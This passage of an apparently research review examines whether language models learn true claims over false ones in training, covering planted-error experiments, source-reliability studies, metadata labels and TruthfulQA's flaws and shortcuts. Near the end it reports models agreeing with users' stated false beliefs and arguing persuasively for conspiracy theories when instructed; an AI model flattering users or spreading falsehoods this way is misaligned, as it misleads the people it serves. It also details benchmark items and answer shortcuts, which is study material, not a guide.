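| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigns the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, nine points more than frequency matching would. If the correct solution is compared with only the wrong one in the corpus, its share rises to 77.6%, which overstates the excess about threefold. Pair accuracy overstates it fourfold. A model of the same size assigned 59.4% after training on a second corpus, which used a different error program and gave each problem either a correct or a wrong solution.

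The smaller models' low shares do not mean that they preferred errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on arithmetic problems with no errors, the largest had a share of 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%. Even so, on the second corpus a model with 12 million parameters already preferred correct solutions, with a share of 57.6%, while on the first no model below 86 million parameters did.

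The 86-million-parameter model still favored correct solutions when random errors were more common. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency matching would give the correct solution 20%. The model gave it 36%, or 31% on problems where all the solutions were the same length. These figures come from two training runs.

When the errors in the main corpora followed coherent rules, no model showed a preference for the correct solution. Models favored it slightly less than 50% of the time, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems with solutions of equal length, they favored the correct one between 46.7% and 49.3% of the time. The type of error also affected the answers models wrote under greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, a model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while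 one trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%.

When a false rule was more common than the true one, models followed it. Krestnikov trained the smallest model on two mixes of correct and false solutions, one 60% false and the other 80% false. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs with the first mix and 90% with the second. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would prefer the false solution in every pair, but the remaining 28% and 10% don't necessarily show resistance to the falsehood, because imperfect learning could also explain them.

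The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov mixed Wikipedia paragraphs with paragraphs in which a program had replaced names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Given a new paragraph and its altered version, models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of cases.

Models sometimes favored the correct solution even when the false rule was consistent. One such rule added a fixed amount to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though the solutions were equally long. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In another experiment, the false rules came with checks that tied them to other kinds of problem. The largest model preferred the correct solution in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the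 checks. Krestnikov did not measure the share in that experiment, so part of the increase may come from the way pair accuracy works.

### Errors that a model can predict

Unlike a coherent error, a random error varies from problem to problem, and the model cannot predict it. To separate these two properties, Krestnikov built arithmetic corpora in which the wrong result is off by one of ten stored amounts. In the "learnable" version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines the amount, so the errors vary but a model can learn to predict them. In harder versions, the amount depends on the sum of two or three last digits.

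Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and scored these errors against the same kind of list, with about 17 possible wrong answers per problem. The correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors, and between 43.1% and 44.7% with learnable ones. With the harder versions, tested only on the two smallest models, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. With a single false rule, which has only one wrong answer per problem, it stayed within a point of 50%. The preference for correct answers over random errors was no stronger at 3.08 billion parameters than at 418 million.

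A share below 50% for the correct answer does not necessarily mean that the model prefers the planted falsehood. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer had a share of 43.4% against the full list but 65.1% against only the wrong answer that the corpus would use. This works out at roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the planted one and 33% for all the other errors together. The learnable errors may have lowered the model's confidence in its arithmetic without the model having learned them, but Krestnikov's saved results cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. The corpora with random and learnable errors also contained different problems, and the models above 474 million parameters had only two training runs each.

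The first version of Krestnikov's paper made stronger claims, partly because it relied on pair accuracy. When two false rules competed instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov took as evidence that models penalise false systems that take more information to describe. But the correct solution's share was 48% in both cases. The second rule had only divided the probability of a false answer between two answers. The share also did not rise in a later experiment, in which Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64.

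Krestnikov withdrew the graded version of the compression argument because of these results. Krestnikov also withdrew two other claims. One was that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, which was an effect of solution length. The other was that the preference against random errors appears at every model size.

### Why one study finds a large effect and another a small one

Abreu and colleagues' 80% is how often a model's top answer is correct, whereas Krestnikov's 59% describes how the model divides its probability before a program picks an answer. Abreu and colleagues' closest figure to Krestnikov's is their accuracy at temperature 1, which was about 20%, the same as the experts' coverage. The improvement Abreu and colleagues found therefore came from decoding. Krestnikov's nine points are a shift in the learned probabilities, which majority voting does not predict.

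The number of sources also differs. Ten million paragraphs about 25,000 entities come to about 400 per entity, or four from each of 100 experts. At 20% coverage, the true version of a fact appears about 80 times, far more often than most false versions. Krestnikov's main corpus pairs one correct solution with one wrong solution, so training on the same pair again doesn't make the correct one more frequent than the wrong one.

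Krestnikov's models solved 52.8% of the test problems, fewer than we might expect given how much scattered errors help greedy decoding. However, they had to calculate an answer, while GPT-2 only had to recall one. The 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem, but they solved 79.5% of differentiation problems and 70.4% of factoring problems. Model size can't be the main reason for the gap between the studies, since the chess models had only 50 million parameters and two of them clearly beat their sources.

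These results are consistent with each other. When sources make different errors, greedy decoding can recover answers that most of them got wrong, and training may also add a small preference for correct answers. Only Krestnikov planted errors that all the sources share, and most of those went uncorrected. The chess model capped at 1500 may be a natural example of the same problem, if players at that level tend to make the same mistakes.

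### What invented data leaves out

Invented facts are arbitrary. Nothing else in the corpus makes Galadron Abyss a more plausible site for Glimmerhold's death than anywhere else, so a model can only go by how often each place is given. Many real falsehoods, by contrast, conflict with other things people write. The false rule $a(b+c)=ab+c$ would give wrong totals on invoices and wrong measurements in building plans, and a large model trained on the web might learn from such conflicts. Krestnikov's experiment with checks provides slight evidence for this, but the largest model in the study had 3.08 billion parameters and was trained only on synthetic mathematics, covering less than half of its corpus in a single pass. These results therefore don't show whether a model with broad knowledge would reject a consistent falsehood.

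Planted errors also lack the clues that real errors carry in their format and tone. Krestnikov's correct and wrong solutions have the same format and tone, while on the web a myth often appears in a different kind of text from its correction. Such clues could help a model separate true statements from false ones, but they could also lead it to repeat a falsehood that looks scholarly.

The share is also hard to apply to ordinary prose, because someone has to list every possible wrong answer. Krestnikov tried this with Wikipedia paragraphs that contained a single name, which had about 2,800 possible replacements. Even a model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name a share of 5.6%, because the many small probabilities of the wrong names added up to far more. A model trained on text with random replacements scored 4.0%, and we cannot tell from a share that low whether the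 model prefers the truth.

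## Experiments with conflicting sources: how training decides which text to believe

Majority voting gives every document the same weight. A model that instead used clues such as house style or bad spelling to give some kinds of document more weight might favour a correct answer even when wrong ones outnumber it, or choose well between two documents that contradict each other.

### The persona hypothesis

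Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed one way this could work. They call each source of text an agent, for example a newspaper or a health agency. No agent is right about everything, but truthful agents may have features in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A group of agents with common features forms a persona. According to the hypothesis, a model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text accordingly, and it can do so only if truthful agents really do share features. Being right about medicine would then be a sign of being right about law. (Joshi and colleagues also offer this as a reason why activations differ between true and false statements.)

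If a model infers a persona while it reads a question, its activations should indicate, before it answers, whether the answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on the questions in *TruthfulQA*. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations for the question alone. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was about 65%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The score rose as the model read more of the question. The probe also beat chance within five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying only on the topic. However, it may have detected misleading questions rather than a persona. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the signal is probably the question's style or a false presupposition in it.

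They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. Part of the gain could come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right when a question has a false presupposition. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

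To test the role of the corpus, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token that named its agent. Each operator had two possible meanings. For example, an operator that could mean addition or subtraction would give either 5 or 1 when applied to 3 and 2. A program randomly chose which meaning counted as true.

In one corpus, two agents nearly always used the true meaning of all four operators, and a third nearly always used the false one. In the other corpus, each of these three agents was right about only two operators, and there was little overlap in which operators they got right. Both corpora also contained four newer agents, who used only three of the operators. The experiment tested what the model would predict when a newer agent used the fourth.

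In the corpus with a truthful cluster, the model gave the true answer about the fourth operator for a newer agent who had been right about the other three, and the false answer for one who had been wrong about them. With the other corpus, there was no such pattern, and the model gave the false answer even for the most truthful newer agent, because that agent most resembled an established agent who was wrong about the fourth operator. Both corpora contained correct uses of that operator, but an agent's accuracy on one operator predicted its accuracy on another only in the first corpus.

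Since the program picked the true meanings at random, nothing in the equations marked the truthful cluster as the right one. The model learned that there were two clusters of agents and which one each agent belonged to. Mistaken agents who agree with each other would form a persona just as well, which is the problem of coherent errors. The model also seemed to work out both clusters' answers before choosing one. Whichever agent was speaking, probes could recover the true answer from the model's activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation.

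### Conflicting biographies

Web text rarely comes with a token that names its author, so any ability a model has to tell sources apart must come mainly from superficial cues of style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether such cues affect what a model learns.

Researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They wrote up one set in one style and the other in a different style, with five versions of each, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on all of these texts. Then they compared the probabilities the model gave to short, plain statements of the conflicting facts. Both sets were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies should favour each about half the time.

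| Favoured style, if any, against the other | All five facts | Birth dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% |
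| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones, most strongly for birth dates. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 64.8% of comparisons, so it was not just matching the style of the test statements. Like Krestnikov's pair accuracy, these figures measure how often one version was more probable, not how much more probable it was.

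The preference grew with model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of pairs. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, did so in 57.2% and 60.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour newspapers because newspapers tend to agree with the rest of the corpus, while novels often don't. To test this, they made up two groups of newspapers, A and B, so the model couldn't know anything about them from earlier training. The model saw conflicting biographies of invented people, one from each group. For some of these people, it also saw biographies that named no newspaper and supported one group's version. When these added biographies were evenly split, the model had almost no preference between the two versions of the other people's lives. When most of them supported group A, the model also favoured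 A's version for the other people, who had no added biographies. The same thing happened when both groups' biographies cited the same fictional paper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

Agreement could also undo the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the added biographies supported the two styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine to one. So the model does not favour formal writing as such. Agreement is also a plausible explanation for how the original preference arose, but Li and colleagues did not show this, because they only fine-tuned models that others had already trained.

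### Learning a source's record

A source can also be right only most of the time. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no named source, each of which matched one outlet's description. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

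The model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions always matched TechNews, 100% when 90% of them matched, 92% when 75% matched, and 60% when half matched. At 75%, the model followed TechNews more often than TechNews had been right. We would expect this if the model had learned the 75% rate correctly and then gave its most probable answer, as in majority voting at low temperature. The task only required the model to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave as the more reliable source described.

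Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from it later. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, called aliases, and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers (for example, that xyz was a queen), and those with the second tag never did.

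The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, so the model had nothing to check them against. It still answered later questions about a new alias better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this result and that of Berglund and colleagues as inference to an explanation, in which a source's reliability explains why other documents agree with it.

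Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not fully explain the effect. The model might store which tag a definition had and give less weight to definitions with the unreliable tag when it answers. But in the standard set-up, a probe could not recover from the model's activations which tag had come with an alias, so the tag more likely affected how much the model learned from the definition during training. It is harder to explain why, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag that was new to it than on those with the reliable tag.

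### Adding source labels to the corpus

If models can learn how reliable a source has been, labeling each document with its source may help. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, whose details the model saw 100 times each. The rest was "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, few of whom appeared more than once. The junk reduced how much the model could store from the useful biographies by up to a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two, and it disappeared if the model saw each useful fact 300 times.

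The junk in this experiment consisted of rarely repeated facts, not false ones. When seven eighths of the text instead consisted of facts about 1,000 people, repeated many times, the model learned the useful biographies as well as it did with no junk. The special token therefore marked text whose contents were often repeated, which would also be true of a website full of popular myths.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the usual way. The usual method needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

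On *TruthfulQA*, one of the ten tests, adding the website names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. However, ordinary training on 240 billion tokens gave 37.8%, as did filtering the corpus for quality, so most of the gain may come from faster learning in general. Each score comes from a single training run.

Replacing every website name with a random string worked just as well on average. The model therefore needed only a label showing which documents came from the same site, not a familiar name such as "Wikipedia". Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or may just organise the text better without regard to its quality. They could not tell which explanation was right.

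Labels also let a user choose a kind of source when asking a question. The model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no web address before each question. It got 60.9% right with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This resembles skill selection, in which the context determines whose text the model imitates.

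Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without labels on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels do help if they are detailed enough. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden features from a short context. This could matter for truthfulness, since people usually ask short questions and don't say what kind of source the answer should draw on.

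### Sources named in the prompt

A trained model's prompt can also contain conflicting sources, for example when a search tool returns several web pages. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that described the same fictional person, place or event but differed in one detail. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Across all 13, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers.

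Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The average shift was 30 percentage points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two different users each had a copy of the table, the shift was 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. So the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order.

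Models can also fail to use information about reliability stated in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with a predicted answer and how often the predictor was said to be right. Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance, or 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates this failure from misjudging how reliable a source is.

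These experiments do not show how a source affects what a model learns in training. The prompt contains both claims and their sources, and the model's weights stay fixed as it reads them. In training, conflicting documents may be millions of documents apart, and each changes the weights slightly. When someone later asks a question, the model can't look back at the documents or their sources to compare them. Schuster and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models, which could have learned to favour official sources in post-training. The training experiments are more direct evidence about what a model says from memory.

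*Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that models can recognize a warning about a text and still learn false claims from it. Researchers fine-tuned models on documents that contained false claims and began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice. Training on the documents still made them more likely to treat the claims as true, and clear signs of falsehood weakened this effect only for egregious claims. In the experiment with aliases, by contrast, a meaningless tag reduced what the model learned, because earlier definitions with that tag had conflicted with other text.

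Repetition may work differently in training too. The biographies that Li and colleagues added to support one side differed in wording and named no source. A nine-to-one majority could therefore represent nine independent sources or one source reworded nine times, and the experiment cannot show whether a model would treat these cases differently.

### When a reliable source disagrees with the majority

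In the experiments with biographies and chatbots, a source counted as reliable when it agreed with other documents. This helps when errors are scattered, because error-prone sources then rarely agree with other documents. It also does more than majority voting, because a model can use a source's record to judge its answer to a question that only two documents address.

Shared errors, however, can mislead a model that judges sources by how often they agree with the majority. Suppose that most documents in a corpus are right about 90 of 100 questions and repeat the same myths on the other ten. A specialist who is right about all 100 agrees with the majority on 90, while a popular digest that copies the most common answer agrees on all 100. The model would rank the digest above the specialist, even though the specialist is right every time the two conflict. It would still rank the specialist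 above a careless website that agrees with the majority on only 60 questions, so the specialist could prevail over a myth that appeared mainly on sites like that.

No experiment here included a source that was right while most of the corpus was wrong. The closest evidence comes from a variation by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which the tags were not always accurate. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned more from false definitions with the reliable tag than from true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training data contained answers that contradicted the false definitions. A source's good record can therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim. This could lead a model to believe a textbook over a popular myth, but it could also lead the model to believe a myth that the textbook repeats. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread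 conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might mislead models in this way, because so much other text appears to support them.

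## Tests of web-trained models on myths and disputed claims

Unlike errors planted by researchers, the errors in web text have not been counted. Researchers can check a web-trained model's answers against reference works, but they usually don't know how many pages in its corpus gave each answer. However, they can test how a model handles falsehoods that people really believe when its training text also includes plenty of conflicting material, a case that experiments with planted errors did not settle.

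### TruthfulQA in 2021

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA from 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One question is about cracking your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3's answer was that it may give you arthritis. Others draw on fiction, such as one about what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. GPT-3's answer was the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov made up.

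To build TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely. They put each one to the largest GPT-3 model several times and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them. Because the filtering removed many myths that GPT-3 did not repeat, a TruthfulQA score does not estimate how many common myths a model repeats.

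Each model answered in a full sentence under greedy decoding, and the researchers judged whether the answer was true and whether it was informative. Claims that hold only within a tradition, such as astrology, counted as false. One question was "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest gave an informative but false answer, that you would have seven years of bad luck.

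The best score came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

| Type of answer | Largest GPT-3, best prompt | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| True but uninformative | 37% | 7% |
| False | 42% | 6% |

Most of GPT-3's true answers were uninformative. Of its informative answers, a third were true, compared with about 94% of the person's.

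The human figure comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It measures what someone can look up, not what the public believes or what a typical web page says. The public would probably do much worse. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (2026) cites a US study in which over 94% of participants held at least one medical misconception and respondents believed about half of the misconceptions. So TruthfulQA showed that GPT-3 repeated many myths, but not that it was less truthful than its average source.

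Larger models did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues had predicted this "inverse scaling", reasoning that a larger model fits its corpus better, myths included. But their selection of questions could have produced the same pattern for GPT-3. If you throw out the questions that one model gets right, that model will look worse than the others on the rest.

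Several checks count against that explanation. GPT-Neo/J, which the researchers had not used to select questions, showed the same trend. Rewording the questions barely changed the scores. When the researchers edited one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. The form of the questions therefore doesn't explain why larger models did worse on the originals.

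Smaller models scored as more truthful partly because their answers were less informative. But the trend also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where a model's score depends on how much probability it assigns to prewritten true and false answers, so less informative answers can't fully explain it. In this version, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a model with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

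Lin and colleagues inferred from the models' behavior that the false answers were imitative, but they did not count how often web pages give each answer. Such a count would be hard to interpret. Many people who write about seven years of bad luck are telling a story or listing superstitions, and don't believe it. A model that answers the mirror question with the superstition may have correctly learned what usually follows those words.

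### Larger models and ordinary facts

A year later, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, found the opposite trend on ordinary facts. They compared five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus. Each model continued a text from its opening sentence, and a program counted names in the continuation as errors if they were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article.

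| Decoding and opening sentence | Errors, 126 million parameters | Errors, 530 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, true opening | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Sampling, false opening | 67.7% | 40.5% |
| Greedy, true opening | 48.6% | 20.9% |
| Greedy, false opening | 54.2% | 28.0% |

"Sampling" here means picking at random from the most probable tokens, which together have 90% of the probability.

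Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their results and TruthfulQA's to the kind of knowledge tested, since they tested specific facts and TruthfulQA tests concepts. The distinction between scattered and shared errors explains the disagreement at least as well. Few pages are likely to give the same wrong birthplace for a politician, but many repeat the myth about broken mirrors, so a model that fits the corpus better should get the birthplace right and still repeat the myth. TruthfulQA's trivia questions support this explanation, because they differ from the myth questions by only a few words but show the opposite trend.

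Greedy decoding lowered the error rate at every model size, which is also what we would expect if most wrong names were scattered alternatives to the right one. But some of the gain may come from repetition. Greedy decoding made the models repeat themselves, and a model that keeps repeating a correct name has fewer chances to add a wrong one.

The opening sentence affected the larger models more. With sampling, a false opening raised the smallest model's error rate by 4 percentage points and the largest model's by 7. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognising the kind of text they are continuing, and so imitate unreliable text more closely. The largest model still made far fewer errors after a false opening than the smallest did after a true one.

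These error rates are approximate, since a name can be correct without appearing in the Wikipedia article, but they agreed fairly well with an expert's judgement of 200 continuations (a correlation of −0.77, where −1 would be perfect agreement).

### The scale trend after 2021

In 2025 the TruthfulQA team reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that inverse scaling had stopped. The most capable models now often had the highest scores, and even base models seemed to improve with scale. The team was unsure whether base models also improved with scale on the main test from 2021, in which models write their own answers without example questions in the prompt.

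Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely TruthfulQA scores follow general ability. They combined 12 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge into one capability score, weighted so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their score on MC1, a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question. The two rankings had a correlation of 81.2% for 26 post-trained models and 69.7% for 27 base models. Among post-trained models, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA ranked these models much as another test of general ability would.

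Ren and colleagues conclude that in chat models a TruthfulQA score "seems to be a rebrand for accuracy". The result for base models matters more to this question, because nobody had trained them to avoid myths. If a better imitator always repeated more myths, the more capable base models should have scored lower, but they did not.

However, Lin and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family in 2021, while Ren and colleagues compared models from many developers, which also differ in age and corpus. The correlation therefore doesn't show why a newer base model might do better. The model might be larger, its developers might have filtered the corpus more carefully, or the web might now have more pages that debunk the myths. The model may also be better at recognising that text laid out like an exam usually continues with the correct answer, which would be a form of skill selection.

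The TruthfulQA team found that post-trained chat models score substantially higher on the test than base models that do equally well on general benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rises faster with capability in chat models than in base models. Chatbots' improvement on TruthfulQA since 2021 therefore reflects both what they learned by imitating text and what people later trained them to say.

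### Errors and shortcuts in TruthfulQA

Some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. Bang and colleagues checked the questions that a large post-trained Llama model had failed and found one whose reference answer is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a time after Thailand decriminalised it. Another question is what "WIKI" stands for, and the reference answer is that it doesn't stand for anything. Llama models explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki" and were marked wrong. For a few questions, the listed correct answer is a refusal such as "I have no comment", so a model loses credit for saying anything else.

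The scoring method also adds errors. MC1 treats the listed answer with the highest total probability as the model's choice, so a false answer can be chosen because its tone is closer to the model's usual style. Bang and colleagues estimate that MC1 marked the Llama model wrong on more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, where its full answer could have been correct.

Other flaws raise scores. The original multiple-choice questions list one true answer with several false ones, some of which are rewordings of each other. Only one answer is correct, so a test-taker can rule out any two that mean the same thing without knowing the subject. The TruthfulQA team therefore released a version with one true and one false answer per question. They argued that models had probably not been using this trick, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. This is weak evidence,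 because random guessing gives 50% with two choices and at most 20% with five or more. The old and new scores were closely correlated, though, so the change hardly affects which models look best.

The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answers to half of the questions without showing it the questions. The model then picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half. Its knowledge may explain part of this, because a claim such as "coughing can help stop a heart attack" can be recognised as false without its question.

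*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that could not rely on knowledge because it received only six features of each answer, such as its length, the number of negations, and how often it used hedging words. It still got 68.9% right. Negation was the main clue. About 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, according to the study's web page. This is partly because the questions are about myths, so the right answer is often "no". But a model that tends to disagree would benefit from this pattern even without knowing the facts. After the researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, the six features were almost useless on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs.

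Even when a shortcut exists, a model may not use it. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that sees both the question and the answers may simply answer the question. The risk that it will use the shortcut is greater when researchers train on TruthfulQA answers, as they do in some work on steering a model's activations towards truth.

Leakage is a bigger problem for recent base models. TruthfulQA and its answers have been on the web since 2021, and Bang and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated because it has entered training data. A recent base model could score well by imitating pages that quote the benchmark. It would have learned the correct answers by ordinary frequency matching, so its score would be weak evidence of how it handles myths that no benchmark covers.

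The format of an answer can affect a model's score. In *TriEval* (2026), three open models scored between 40% and 83% on 30 TruthfulQA questions, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0%. Claude wrote explanations instead of single letters, so the scoring program could not read its answers.

### Myths and conspiracy theories in newer models

More recent tests use other questions, and nearly all are of post-trained models. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski put 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination to four chatbots (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT, the least accurate, got 86%. The questions came from a government website, so the chatbots may have learned from the same pages. But falsehoods about vaccines are also common on the web, and the chatbots rarely chose them.

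People may now be less reliable than language models on some subjects. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports this for popular psychology. Unlike the participant in the TruthfulQA study, most people don't look up every claim before deciding whether to believe it.

Different models may share the mistakes that remain. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about magnetic resonance imaging, includes ten questions about misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed one, and Llama 3.3 missed two. All four missed one question in common. If each model's mistakes were randomly distributed, the chance of such an overlap would be 1 in 500. A misconception common in their training text would explain it, but so would a question that is badly worded or harder than the rest.

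A direct question is also an easy test. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* (2026) reports that experts gave ChatGPT only moderate marks for correcting misinformation, even though the questions were neutral. It warns that ChatGPT might do worse when users state a false belief as fact, because models tend to agree with what a user appears to believe.

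Misleading evidence can have a similar effect. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how models rate false claims after reading deceptive evidence for them. For the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from below 2 to 3.9 after three rounds, where a higher rating means more belief. A model can therefore reject a false claim when asked about it directly, but accept it once the prompt includes a seemingly good argument. The answer it gives before seeing the argument is better evidence of what it learned in training.

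Results on conspiracy theories depend on what researchers count as one. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) gave models survey questions that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking. The models agreed moderately with statements that nothing happens by coincidence and that the truth is hidden from the public, but tended to reject beliefs about UFOs. They also agreed moderately with statements in favour of open-minded thinking, so some of the agreement may reflect a general tendency to agree. A vague statement about hidden truths is also not clearly false, since governments and companies do keep secrets, so rejecting a specific theory is better evidence of truthfulness.

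Models that reject conspiracy theories by default can still argue for them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), nearly 4,000 Americans each discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the theories, and telling other models to give only accurate information made them much less persuasive when they argued for the theories. So models can still produce convincing falsehoods after post-training, and what a chatbot tells people depends on its instructions and its developers' choices as well as on the text it learned from.

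### Myth tests and guessing tests

A model that has stopped repeating myths may still make up facts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular wrong answers from its training text. Other benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, test whether a model makes up an answer or declines to answer when it has not learned the right one.

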